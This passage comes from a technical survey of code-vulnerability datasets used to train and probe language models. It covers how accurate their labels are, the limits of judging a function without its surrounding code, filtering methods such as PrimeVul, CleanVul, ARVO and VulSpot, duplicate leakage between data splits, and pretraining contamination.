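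The study covers bugs in general, in mature Java projects, whereas all the audited datasets in the table except CVEfixes consist of C and C++ code. Security fixes may contain fewer unrelated changes. Le and Babar found that publicly reported vulnerability fixes changed an average of 1.44 files in OpenSSL and 1.05 in FFmpeg. They checked 195 files from the fixes that changed more than one file, and discarded only 22 as not vulnerable. But they accepted any file that defined, contained or used vulnerable code, and they didn't separate the repair from other edits within a file.

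### Flaws that depend on the caller

Risse and colleagues also argue that it is usually impossible to tell whether a function is vulnerable from the function alone, because the answer depends on code outside it. This objection would apply even if every label were correct. They surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that in 88% of them the detector has to decide from a single function.

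Their first example is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite. A function receives a number called `num_splits` and divides by it without checking that it isn't zero, so the program crashes if it is. But if every caller made sure the number was never zero, there would be no vulnerability, even though the function's code would be the same.

The two judges concluded that a reader could not identify the flaw from the function alone in any of the 151 functions whose vulnerable labels they had confirmed. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the reader would need to know what another function does. In 40% to 47%, the flaw depended on which values the function could receive as arguments. The few remaining cases depended on type definitions, global settings or the system the program runs on.

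Risse and colleagues then took 90 functions marked safe, 30 from each dataset, and tried to invent a program in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82. One of these, `HTTP_Clone` from the web cache Varnish, has no known flaw in Varnish but tries to use a null pointer in the invented program. The test shows that the function's text alone doesn't justify the safe label. The labels may still be correct, which the researchers didn't check.

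If a function's text isn't enough to determine its label, the high scores of published detectors need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurs in a function, with no information about the order of operations. This took 30 minutes on a laptop. They measured its F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector. The classifier scored 86% on Big-Vul, compared with 96% for the best published detector they found, and 62% on Devign, compared with 68%. On DiverseVul it scored only 11%, compared with 48%. So at least two of the datasets contain shortcuts that have little to do with how a flaw works. Risse and colleagues concede that they haven't proved that published detectors use them.

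They discuss several ways forward:

- A detector could abstain when the function alone doesn't settle the question. By their own count, it would then almost never answer.
- It could judge larger units, such as files or modules, although a warning about a whole file is less useful to the person who has to find the flaw. Smaller units, such as single lines, probably wouldn't help.
- It could receive a slice, meaning the statements from several functions that affect one suspicious operation. Someone then has to choose the operation first, which is part of the detection problem.
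- It could receive the entire repository along with the function. All three datasets record the commit, so researchers could reconstruct this context. Shortcuts in the data would still be a problem, since detectors already score well without any context.
- It could state the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable, or write a test that triggers the flaw in the real program.

The last option takes the most work but is the most convincing, because a working test doesn't depend on anyone's label. Ding and colleagues agree about the underlying problem, writing that classifying isolated functions may be "asking an impossible question". They recommend giving models more of the surrounding code.

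The 82 safe functions count against the objection that the judges were too strict. A reviewer would call an unchecked division a weakness without looking at the callers, and a model might represent weaknesses in this sense. But if almost any function is dangerous in some imaginable program, that kind of danger doesn't separate the functions marked vulnerable from those marked safe.

Fix pairs avoid part of the objection because both versions of a function usually have the same callers. Whatever those callers do, the version with an added check is normally at least as safe as the one without it, so the text of the two versions is often enough to tell which is riskier. This comparison can fail if the commit also changes the callers, or if the function changed only because another did. It also doesn't help a probe that has to label one function at a time. At best, such a probe can detect a model's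 guess about how programs typically call functions of that kind.

### Training and testing on noisy labels

A dataset with many wrong labels can still be useful for training. Le and Babar studied this with D2A's automatic labels for OpenSSL and FFmpeg. D2A lists 1,585 commits in the two projects as vulnerability fixes, but only 33 of them also appear in the NVD or the projects' own security advisories. Le checked 68 of the other commits in each project, and Babar reviewed the results. They accepted a commit if its message, its code or a public report made a security fix evident. They accepted 32% of the sample in OpenSSL and 63% in FFmpeg.

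Some of the accepted commits were silent fixes that human-labelled collections miss. In one OpenSSL commit, the developers described a demonstrated attack but did not assign it a CVE identifier because it only worked from the same machine.

Le and Babar then trained detectors to classify whole files, using 36 combinations of text features and learning algorithms. They always tested on human-labelled files and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

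| Average score by training data | OpenSSL | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.530 | 0.784 |
| D2A labels only | 0.618 | 0.649 |
| Both | 0.647 | 0.801 |

In OpenSSL, the noisy D2A labels alone worked better than the clean human ones. The project had 141 human-labelled vulnerable files, compared with 1,733 from D2A. If a third of those were right, D2A still supplied about four times as many real examples. In FFmpeg, where the numbers of real examples were closer, the clean labels worked better. Adding D2A's labels to the human ones in OpenSSL raised the share of vulnerable files that the detectors found from 37% to 71%, but the share of warnings that were correct fell from 83% to 62%.

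Le and Babar conclude that D2A's noisy labels are unreliable for testing detectors. Croft and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. They trained a detector called LineVul on each dataset and ran it on the functions they had checked by hand. The original labels marked all these functions as vulnerable, so every warning counted as correct. With the corrected labels, 29% of the warnings were false alarms for Devign, 50% for Big-Vul and 80% for D2A. These rates are slightly higher than the share of wrong labels in each sample, so LineVul flagged at least as large a share of the mislabelled functions as of the vulnerable ones.

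A probe trained on noisy pairs might still yield a useful direction, because unrelated errors partly cancel when the pairs are averaged. But the evidence that the direction represents vulnerability is the probe's score on held-out pairs. If those pairs have the same kinds of errors, a good score may only show that the probe has learned the errors.

Le and Babar also tried to remove the wrong labels automatically. Their best method, confident learning, drops examples that are probably mislabelled according to a model trained on cleaner data. It raised the average score of the detectors trained on both kinds of labels by about 5%, while keeping less than half of D2A's files. But in the samples they inspected, 82% of the OpenSSL files the method had kept were not vulnerable, and 69% of the FFmpeg files it had dropped were vulnerable.

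## Attempts to build cleaner pairs, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several teams have tried to improve on the standard recipe's labels by reading every fix by hand, keeping only the clear cases, asking language models to judge, running the programs, or marking each label with a degree of confidence. Teams now report that about 90% of the labels in the best collections are correct, compared with the 25% to 60% that Chen and colleagues found for the standard recipe. At 90%, a direction that responds only to flaws could rank about 95% of pairs correctly. But every method improves its labels by leaving pairs out, and the omitted pairs aren't a random sample of flaws.

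### Reading every fix

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, needed clean pairs for SVEN, a method that trains a small add-on to push a language model towards secure or insecure code. The add-on learns from the code that a fix changed, so it would also learn from any unrelated edits in the same diff. Other researchers now also call the dataset SVEN.

He and Vechev started from three collections: Big-Vul and CrossVul, which draw on CVE records, and VUDENC, whose creators searched GitHub for Python commits with certain keywords. The two researchers read the commits for the weakness types they wanted and kept only true security fixes. One VUDENC commit only changed a directory name, but it had been labeled a fix for a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, because its message contained the words "path" and "fix". Other commits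 repaired a real flaw but also restructured unrelated code. He and Vechev also dropped some genuine fixes that would not carry over to everyday programming, such as one that relies on a check found only in the network tool tcpdump.

This left 803 pairs, or 1,606 functions, in nine CWEs. All the pairs come from real commits. Each CWE is on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses and has more than 40 fixes.

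Ding and colleagues found that 94% of the labels were correct in a sample of 50 functions from SVEN, so the share for the whole dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. They used their three-judge vote for every dataset except SVEN.

The set is small and rather lopsided. A quarter of the pairs involve SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. These are all in Python, in functions averaging 18 lines, while the out-of-bounds reads are all in C or C++, in functions averaging 188 lines. A probe that seemed to distinguish these two weaknesses might only be distinguishing Python from C or C++. Comparing the vulnerable and fixed code within each pair avoids this problem.

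He and Vechev also trained their add-on with about 19 times as many pairs, taken unchecked from the same three sources. Training on the small, clean set gave them better control over security and code that worked more often. Le and Babar had seen the opposite in OpenSSL, where a large, noisy set trained better detectors than a small, clean one. One possible explanation from He and Vechev is that their add-on only adjusts a model that can already write code, which takes less data than learning to detect flaws.

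### Keeping only the clear cases

Ding and colleagues wanted SVEN's accuracy without the manual work. For their dataset, PrimeVul, they merged Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. A function in PrimeVul counts as vulnerable only if it passes at least one of two rules:

- It is the only function that the fix commit changed.
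- The NVD's description names the function, or it names the file and the commit changed no other function there.

The libplist function passes the second rule, because its CVE description mentions `parse_string_node` by name. Ding and colleagues checked a sample of 50 functions from each rule by hand and found that 86% of the first rule's labels were correct and 92% of the second's. The difference of three functions is too small to show that the second rule is better.

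The rules are easy to apply, and they gave PrimeVul 6,968 functions labeled vulnerable, from 755 projects and covering 140 CWEs. But they also seem to discard at least 5,000 real cases. DiverseVul alone has 18,945 functions labeled vulnerable, and if 60% of those labels are right, it contains over 11,000 real cases. PrimeVul draws on DiverseVul and three other collections, yet it contains only about 6,000. The accuracy figures for both datasets come from small samples, so the loss is a rough estimate.

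PrimeVul has fewer pairs than vulnerable functions, because some fixes delete the function. Ding and colleagues also required the two versions in a pair to share at least 80% of their text, to make the pairs a hard test for detectors. That left 5,480 pairs, which are closer to minimal pairs than an unfiltered set would be.

### Letting a language model decide

PrimeVul's second rule requires a CVE record, which most security fixes on GitHub don't have. In *CLEANVUL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for fixes without relying on CVE records. They searched 5,352,105 commits from 127,063 repositories for keywords, which left 43,029 changed functions. The keywords also matched unrelated commits, including one whose message was about an attack on peaceful towns in a computer game. The researchers read a random sample of 487 of the changed functions and found that only 28.7% were vulnerability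 fixes.

To clean up the pairs, a simple filter first removes test code based on file and function names. A language model then scores each remaining change from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a fix). The model's input includes the function before and after the change, the commit message and the other functions that the commit changed. Users of the data can choose a cut-off score.

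| Minimum score | Changes kept | Correct in the sample | Implied number of real fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 43,029 | 28.7% | 12,300 |
| 1 | 26,518 | 43.1% | 11,400 |
| 2 | 16,277 | 57.7% | 9,400 |
| 3 | 8,198 | 90.6% | 7,400 |
| 4 | 6,368 | 97.3% | 6,200 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The main version of CleanVul uses a cut-off of 3, which removes about 30,000 wrong labels and about 5,000 correct ones.

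The 90.6% depends on fewer functions than the sample size suggests. If the sample resembles the whole set, only about 90 of its 487 changes scored 3 or higher. People also find the judgements difficult. When pairs of researchers labelled 775 changes to compare models, their agreement was 0.681, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Against those labels, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 82% and the newer GPT-4o had 75%, so a different judge would have produced a noticeably different dataset.

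A language model used as the judge keeps the fixes it recognises, so the remaining pairs probably over-represent flaws that are easy for such models to detect. A probe might therefore do better on these pairs than on flaws in general. But the judge has an easier task than the probe, because it is given both versions of the code and the commit message. The message seems to matter little, since GPT-4's score fell by only one point without it.

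The lead researcher of CleanVul also led work on a larger set, TitanVul. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) merged seven existing collections, including Big-Vul, PrimeVul and CleanVul, into 304,726 pairs. In 180,241 of these, nearly all from Big-Vul, the "vulnerable" and "fixed" code was identical. Removing these pairs and the duplicates within each collection left about 100,000.

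Three language-model roles then examined each pair. An "auditor" assessed the diff, the commit message and the CWE, a "critic" looked for mistakes in that assessment, and a third role weighed both and scored how likely the change was to be a security fix. This left 38,863 pairs. The abstract for the 2026 conference version, *Out of Distribution Out of Luck*, gives the count as 38,548.

TitanVul is also meant to contain only self-contained fixes. Li and colleagues call a fix self-contained if the CWE label, commit message and diff make it clear. This is a lower standard than that of Risse and colleagues, whose judges couldn't identify a single flaw from the function alone. The diff shows where to look, which is information that a probe reading only one side of the pair doesn't have.

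The 92% accuracy figure in the TitanVul paper is for BenchVul, a separate test set with 50 pairs for each of MITRE's top 25 weaknesses. Seven researchers reviewed 275 of the BenchVul pairs and confirmed 253. Ouchebara and Dupont list TitanVul's own accuracy as 94%, citing the conference version of the paper.

The 2025 paper's evidence for TitanVul is indirect. Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a small model for code, on each collection and tested it on BenchVul, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 76.7% after training on TitanVul, 64.7% after training on all the public collections merged without the language-model filter, and 51.9% after training on Big-Vul. The filter helped on this test, but according to Ouchebara and Dupont, language models wrote 82% of BenchVul. On BenchVul's C and C++ portion, training on TitanVul gave only slightly higher accuracy than training on PrimeVul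 (73.0% compared with 70.6%).

### Running the program

Running the code can settle some of the cases on which readers and models disagree. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) builds on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested open-source programs with large numbers of generated inputs since 2016 and records the inputs that cause crashes. The programs run with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it misuses memory, so errors that might otherwise go unnoticed show up as crashes.

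For each recorded flaw, ARVO rebuilds the old version of the program and checks that it crashes on the recorded input. It then rebuilds the version that OSS-Fuzz lists as fixed and checks that it does not crash on the same input. If either check fails, ARVO excludes the flaw.

ARVO then looks for the commit that stopped the crash. OSS-Fuzz typically rechecks each flaw once a day, so there may be many commits between the last crash and the first clean run. ARVO tests a commit near the middle of that range, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats this until it finds the first commit that doesn't crash. In one case from the image-processing software ImageMagick, OSS-Fuzz's record pointed to a commit that only updated the change log. The actual fix was somewhere among 14 commits that touched 83 files.

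Most of the work on ARVO goes into rebuilding old software. ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 components, and each has to be in a version that worked with ImageMagick at the time. ARVO reproduced 81 of 100 randomly chosen flaws, compared with 37 for OSS-Fuzz's own tool. The most recent rebuild of the dataset took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores. The dataset now contains 6,138 flaws in 311 projects, all in C or C++. Some crashes share a patch, so there are about 4,600 distinct patches. Only 221 of the flaws are linked to a CVE identifier, so ARVO probably overlaps little with the collections that start from CVE records.

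If an input crashes a program before a patch but not after it, the old program had a fault, but the patch may not have fixed it. A change to the compiler settings, or to the small test program that feeds in the input, can also stop the crash. Mei and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and estimated that 89.4% of ARVO's patches are real fixes. All 300 came from flaws that a second dataset, OSS-Fuzz-OSV, also covers. Where both datasets listed the same patch, 97% were correct, compared with 63% of ARVO's patches where the datasets listed different ones. Programs in the overlap depend on an average of 0.83 other components, compared with 4.05 in ARVO as a whole, so accuracy could be lower for the more complicated programs outside the overlap.

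Running the code also exposed errors that would be hard to find by reading the records. About one in seven OSS-Fuzz records had a wrong crash or a wrong fix. The listed fix for one buffer overflow changed only a README file, and the real fix came almost two years later. More than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed still crashed the newest version of the program.

ARVO's labels apply to commits, so a researcher who wants pairs of functions still has to decide which function was vulnerable. The crash report helps by listing the functions that were running at the time, but only 54% of the patches change one of them. A commit that stops the crash can also include unrelated changes.

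### Grading the labels

The other collections either keep a pair or drop it. In VulSpot, from November 2026, Ouchebara and Dupont keep more of the uncertain pairs and record how strong the evidence is for each.

The dataset starts from all 404,454 CVE records in the NVD. Of these, 30,773 have a link tagged "Patch" that leads to a commit on GitHub or on the Linux kernel's server. A program discards merge commits, commits that touch more than 300 files, and backports of a fix that it already has. If a CVE still has several fix commits, the program drops that CVE. It then matches the old and new versions of each function by name, signature and order. This produces 1,251,421 entries, of which 503,332 remain after filtering and the removal of exact duplicates. The remaining entries cover 21 languages and include safe functions from the same files. The C and C++ part has 15,932 vulnerable functions,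 of which 14,891 are paired with a fixed version.

Each vulnerable function gets one of three confidence tiers:

- *High:* the commit changes only this function, or the CVE description names it.
- *Medium:* the commit changes several files, and this is the only function it changes in its file.
- *Low:* the commit changes several functions in the file, and the commit message names this one.

A changed function that meets none of these conditions never gets a vulnerable label, so VulSpot also misses some vulnerable functions. In C and C++, 81% of the vulnerable functions are in the high tier, 17% in the medium tier and 3% in the low tier.

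Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet audited the tiers by hand. The high tier's rules closely resemble PrimeVul's, which suggests an accuracy of around 86% to 92%, but the mix of projects is very different. They also point out that a commit that changes a single function may be only part of a fix.

VulSpot also has some evidence about the fixed side of its pairs, which the earlier audits didn't measure. It flags a fixed function if a later CVE led to another patch for it, and 9% of the fixed functions in the C and C++ pairs have this flag. Some of those later flaws may be in code that programmers added after the fix, but the flag also misses flaws that nobody has found yet.

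The dataset's main novelty is that it assigns a location to flaws with additive fixes. Earlier datasets located a flaw by marking the lines that the fix deleted or changed, and an additive fix usually has no such lines. In 946 functions the diff does mark something, but for a bad reason, such as an existing line being indented when the programmer wrapped it in a new check. About a third of the vulnerable C and C++ functions have additive fixes, rising to 42% for memory leaks and 40% for the use of NULL pointers.

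VulSpot compares whole statements and ignores spacing. It groups neighbouring insertions and looks for an existing statement, called the anchor, that uses the same variable. For the libplist fix, the anchor is the `memcpy`. The strongest rules match specific patterns like this one, such as a check and the use it protects, or a release of memory and the statement that allocated it. Weaker rules accept any shared name. If no name is shared, VulSpot picks the next statement, or the previous one at the end of a function.

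This gives a location to 99.3% of the functions that had none, but nobody has reported how many of the locations are right. The best anchor comes from a strong rule in 54.5% of these functions, only from a shared name in 27.7%, and only from position in 7.6%.

VulSpot is also mostly Linux code. In February 2024 the kernel project gained the authority to assign its own CVE identifiers, and it has since issued thousands a year. Linux now supplies 75.1% of the dataset's vulnerable C and C++ functions and 74.3% of the pairs, leaving about 3,800 pairs from all other projects. A direction averaged over the full set would mostly reflect how kernel developers fix vulnerabilities.

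Ouchebara and Dupont provide a balanced version that limits the number of recent kernel CVEs. This reduces Linux's share to 29.7%, but also reduces the number of vulnerable functions to 5,629. The share of functions in the high-confidence tier falls from 81% to 67%, so the removed kernel functions were mostly high-confidence. Selecting only the most reliable labels from the full set therefore increases Linux's share.

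### Accuracy, size and variety

| Collection | Size | Measured accuracy | What the check asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 803 pairs | 94% | Is the function vulnerable? |
| PrimeVul | 5,480 pairs | 86% to 92% | Is the function vulnerable? |
| CleanVul, cut-off 3 | 8,198 pairs | 90.6% | Does the change fix a vulnerability? |
| TitanVul | 38,863 pairs | 94%, as listed by Ouchebara and Dupont | |
| ARVO | 6,138 flaws | 89.4% | Does the commit fix the flaw behind the crash? |
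| VulSpot, C and C++ | 14,891 pairs | None yet | |

The accuracy figures are too close together, and the samples too small, to rank the collections. The figures also measure different things. A commit can fix the flaw that caused a crash and still change five functions, only one of which contained it.

The collections differ much more in which flaws they contain. PrimeVul's first rule and VulSpot's high tier both favour repairs that fit inside one function. If a programmer fixes an overflow by passing the buffer's size through several functions, the flaw is included only if a description names the vulnerable function. PrimeVul's 80% rule removes flaws whose repair required rewriting much of the function. It is also more likely to exclude short functions, because a two-line repair changes a much larger share of a five-line function than of a hundred-line one.

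CleanVul can include flaws that never had a CVE, but its keyword search misses silent fixes with vague commit messages, and its language model probably misses subtle flaws. Of the 43,029 changes that went into its filter, 61% are in Java and only 125 are in C++. TitanVul requires a fix to be self-contained, which makes it less likely to include flaws that depend on other parts of the program.

ARVO excludes any flaw that doesn't cause a crash, such as a missing permission check. It also tends to miss race conditions, which occur only when two operations happen to overlap in time. When Mei and colleagues tried their method on 100 crash reports from the Linux kernel, 20 of the programs ran without crashing, typically because the flaw was a race condition. VulSpot covers race conditions better, with 589 vulnerable functions in that category, but it excludes flaws whose repair took several commits.

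Most of these filters favour small, local repairs, many of which add a check. The resulting pairs look more like minimal pairs, but their repairs may also be more alike. A direction computed from the pairs could therefore respond mainly to the added checks, even if every label is correct.

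## Duplicates, leakage and contamination

Correct labels don't guarantee a fair test. Researchers score a probe on held-out code to find out whether it learned something general, and that only works if the held-out code is new to both the probe and the language model. Code from public repositories can fail to be new in four ways:

- *Copies.* The same function, or a slightly altered version, is in both the training and the test data.
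- *Divided pairs.* One side of a fix pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data.
- *Shared projects and dates.* The training data contains other code from the projects in the test data, or code written later than the test data.
- *Pretraining.* The language model's own training data contained the function, the fix or the advisory.

Leakage occurs when copies of the same code, the two versions in a pair, or code from the same project are divided between the training and test sets. Researchers can prevent this when they split their data. Contamination comes from pretraining, and undoing it requires training a new model.

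### Copies in the older datasets

In their study of label accuracy, Croft and colleagues also searched their four datasets for duplicates. They counted a function as a duplicate if another function in the dataset had the same label and was identical or differed only in names, values or a few statements. They then trained the detector LineVul on each dataset and tested it twice, once on all the test functions and once without those that had a duplicate in the training data. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients.

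| Dataset | Duplicates | Score with copies | Score without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

With duplicates removed, the detector trained on D2A found 5% of the vulnerable functions instead of 63%. D2A contains duplicates because it lists a function again each time the analyser flags another line in it, and because two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, share much of their code. Duplicates can also arise when a dataset includes the same function from several versions of a project, or when a file contains near-identical functions, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it.

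The score on Big-Vul hardly changed, so duplicates don't always inflate a result. That doesn't make Big-Vul a good test, because the word-counting classifier that Risse and colleagues trained also did well on it.

Copies of test functions can also enter at an earlier stage of training. *R+R* (2025) examined models that learn to repair vulnerabilities by training first on ordinary bug fixes and then on security fixes. The two datasets overlapped significantly, so carefully splitting only the security fixes would not have kept the test functions out of the training data.

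Croft and colleagues ignored near-copies with opposite labels, because a detector should be able to tell them apart. Their duplicate rates therefore leave out the most common near-copies in a set of fix pairs, which are the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function.

### Near-copies in VulSpot

Ouchebara and Dupont did count fixed versions. To find near-copies, they break each function into overlapping sequences of five tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences from two functions, the overlap is

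$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and the functions are near-duplicates if this is at least 80%. VulSpot's C and C++ part has 283,361 functions, so checking every combination would take about 40 billion comparisons. A hashing method finds the likely matches much faster, at the price of only approximating the overlap. It put 46,708 of the functions into 20,864 groups of two or more near-duplicates.

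After a small fix, the overlap between the two versions can be above or below the 80% threshold. If a fix inserts $k$ tokens at one point in a function of $n$ tokens, and no sequence occurs twice, the overlap is $(n-8)/(n+k)$. If the fix adds a 20-token check, for example, the versions are near-duplicates only if the old function had at least 120 tokens.

Ouchebara and Dupont then compared ways of splitting the data, with 80% of it for training. When they assigned functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training data, and 50% had their own fixed version there as a near-duplicate. A random split divides even more pairs than that. About 93% of the vulnerable functions have a fixed version in the dataset, and 80% of those versions would land in the training data, so roughly 75% of the vulnerable test functions would have their fixed version there.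 The 25-point difference comes from pairs whose two versions differ too much to count as near-duplicates.

Assigning whole commits at random keeps the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function in the same split, but 16% of the vulnerable test functions still had a near-duplicate in the training set. This can happen when one project copies code from another or when programmers fix the same function more than once.

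VulSpot comes with two splits. One is chronological, with older CVEs for training and the newest for testing, and the other holds out a tenth of the projects for testing. In the chronological split, Ouchebara and Dupont drop the 4,517 functions that have a near-duplicate in an earlier part of the data. After this step, no test function has a near-duplicate in training, although copies just below the 80% threshold can remain. PrimeVul's chronological split lacks this step, so near-duplicates can still appear in both training and test data.

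### One function with both labels

Some functions appear in a dataset twice, with identical text and opposite labels. This can happen when a later commit undoes a repair because the repair broke something else. The old text is on the vulnerable side of a pair, but it also appears later as an ordinary, unmarked function. It can also happen when another project copied the function before the repair and never fixed its copy. When VulSpot removes exact duplicates, it keeps the earliest one and flags any conflict between their labels. Across all 21 languages, 4,682 functions have this flag.

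The same code can have conflicting labels without anyone making a mistake, because a later CVE can make the fixed side of one pair the vulnerable side of the next.

When the same function appears with both labels, a probe that is given only the function must get one of them wrong, because identical code produces identical hidden states. Many such conflicts can ruin training. In D2A, 47% of the entries had an exact copy with the opposite label, and LineVul learned nothing useful until Croft and colleagues removed them.

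### What the split does to a probe's score

A near-copy of a test example in the training data helps a probe if both copies have the same label. When a pair is divided between training and test data, the two sides have opposite labels. A probe that has memorised the fixed side as safe will tend to wrongly classify the vulnerable side as safe too, so dividing pairs can lower the probe's score. Dividing pairs is more likely to raise the score when both sides have the same correct answer, for example when the probe is trained to identify the type of weakness.

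Melo and colleagues measured how much probe scores change when cross-validation keeps the two sides of each pair together. Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. Ordinary cross-validation can put the two sides of a pair in different folds. Keeping them together changed the AUROC, the chance that a random vulnerable function outscores a random safe one (0.5 for guessing), by 0.055 for probes that read the last token and by 0.016 for probes that read an average over all tokens. Melo and colleagues don't state which method gave the higher scores.

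Those numbers are small, but the signal is small too. The best probe on averaged hidden states reached 0.648, which is 0.148 above guessing, so a change of 0.016 is about a tenth of the signal. If last-token probes in two papers differ by 0.05, the split alone could explain the difference.

Even when both versions in a pair stay in the same split, the training and test data can share projects and dates. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) tested the effects of both kinds of overlap on a detector whose probe reads a function along with information about the surrounding code. They trained it on PrimeVul and kept all the functions from a commit in the same fold. When they also kept each project in a single fold, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, so the probe wasn't relying mainly on project-specific patterns.

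The probe was less accurate on the newest code. With the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, its accuracy was 66.2% in cross-validation but 60.0% on PrimeVul's test set, which is more recent than the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Lbath and Amini suggest that the shift towards newer code caused the drop. Near-copies from other commits may also have raised the cross-validation score a little. But separating the projects would have removed many of those copies, and doing so lowered accuracy by less than half as much as moving to newer code did.

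### What the language model has already processed

A researcher who finds leakage can split the data again. Contamination is harder to deal with, because few developers publish their models' training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard had open training data, both of them versions of StarCoder2. Most public pairs are also older than the models that researchers now study, so their dates don't rule out contamination. Big-Vul stops in 2019, PrimeVul in 2023 at the latest and TitanVul in 2024.

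*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) distinguishes three ways that pretraining can give a model an advantage. The model's training data may contain a commit from the test set, other code from the same project, or an advisory or mailing-list message about the flaw.

Comparing the two versions in a fix pair cancels some of the effect of contamination. For example, exposure to libplist during training affects the hidden states for both versions of `parse_string_node`. Even if the model had learned about CVE-2017-6435, that wouldn't separate the versions unless the model could also identify which one it was processing. The larger risk is that the training data contained only one version, because exposure would then correlate with the label.

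Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured this for 16,899 pairs of ordinary single-statement Java bugs and their fixes. They searched for each version in the Stack v2, the public collection of code on which StarCoder2 trained. The dataset is 68 terabytes, too large to search directly, so they used a compact index of 50-character pieces, which can occasionally report a false match. They also tested which version each model assigned a higher probability. The table gives the results for StarCoder2-7B, one of the eight models Melo and colleagues probed.

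| Versions in the training data | Share of pairs | Fix preferred, by overall predictability | Fix preferred, by least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 78% |

The model's preference moved towards whichever version of the code had been in its training data when measured by overall predictability, but it favoured the fix in every group when measured by the least probable token. Familiarity can therefore reverse one measure of a model's preference without reversing another. These results don't show which measure a direction in the hidden states would resemble.

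The shares limit how much familiarity could explain. A direction that responded only to familiarity, and scored the less familiar version as vulnerable, would rank the 14% correctly, the 7% wrongly and the rest at chance, for a within-pair ranking accuracy of about 54%. That is far below the accuracy Melo and colleagues found. But these were ordinary Java bugs, and the shares could be different for security fixes in C libraries that thousands of projects copy.

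### Looking for memorised security fixes

Direct searches for security fixes in training data have found little overlap so far. *VulKey* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing vulnerabilities, found 13 of PrimeVul's 435 test samples (3%) in the training data of the original StarCoder. The tool repaired only 2 of those 13 correctly. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) looked at software engineering benchmarks more generally and found that an average of 0.7% of the items in C and C++ benchmarks had leaked, compared with 2.8% in Java. Leakage in a single benchmark can be far higher than the average, and it reached 55.7% in one Java benchmark.

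When a model's training data is secret, researchers can test whether the model reproduces text that may have been in it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages from PrimeVul, along with the project's name and the commit's identifier, and asked for the rest. They did the same with 100 functions. No model completed any message or function, even when a 75% match in wording counted as a success.

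Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. It is good evidence against word-for-word memory, but a text can influence a model that cannot recite it. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that, on a well-known benchmark of ordinary bugs, several models are good at naming the file that needs repair without being told how the project is organised. Evertz and colleagues also found no trace of PrimeVul's repositories in the web crawls used for GPT-3. But developers of code models can take code from software archives instead, as was done for the Stack v2, and *VulKey* found 13 of the test samples in such a collection.

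Experiments with deliberate leakage show how much it can inflate scores. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of a small code model, its F1 score rose by between 0.08 and 0.11. *RustMizan* (2026) trained models on an entire benchmark of Rust vulnerabilities and then rewrote the test code. This removed up to 71.2 points of the inflation in scores for locating the vulnerable lines, but some models still judged very accurately whether code was vulnerable. Both experiments trained the models on the labels as well as the code. Ordinary pretraining is a weaker form of exposure because the label, if it is present at all, is usually in a separate document from the code.

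Matching CVE numbers is a poor way to measure a model's exposure to test code. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, collected 417 pairs from the Linux kernel and trained three models further on each of five public datasets. About 60% of the pre-2025 CVEs also appeared in at least one of those datasets, yet the models gained no consistent advantage on them. For these overlapping CVEs, the datasets often contained a different function from the same fix, or only a safe version.

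They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples carried no usable information, but their own counts support at most 49%. Of the 281 samples, they list 88 with the wrong CWE and 49 whose vulnerable function was missing from the training data. The broader point still holds, because two datasets can share a CVE without sharing any code.

### Tests on recent fixes

The obvious way to avoid contamination is to test a model on vulnerabilities from after its cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting training data. Several teams have compared scores from before and after the cutoff, and they have found little sign of memorisation:

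- *CyberGym* (2025) had AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities and found no statistically significant difference for any model.
- *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in how often models made errors in their reasoning about vulnerable code.
- Zibaeirad and Vieira's eight models, before any further training, had an average accuracy of 44.3% on the older Linux functions and 44.7% on those from 2025. This counts refusals to decide as errors, and even the best model was barely above chance.
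- In *JavaVulBench* (2026), the four strongest models did better on the newer vulnerabilities, possibly because the older ones were harder.

All of these comparisons concern what models answer or do. Lbath and Amini propose, as future work, testing probes on vulnerabilities newer than each model's cutoff.

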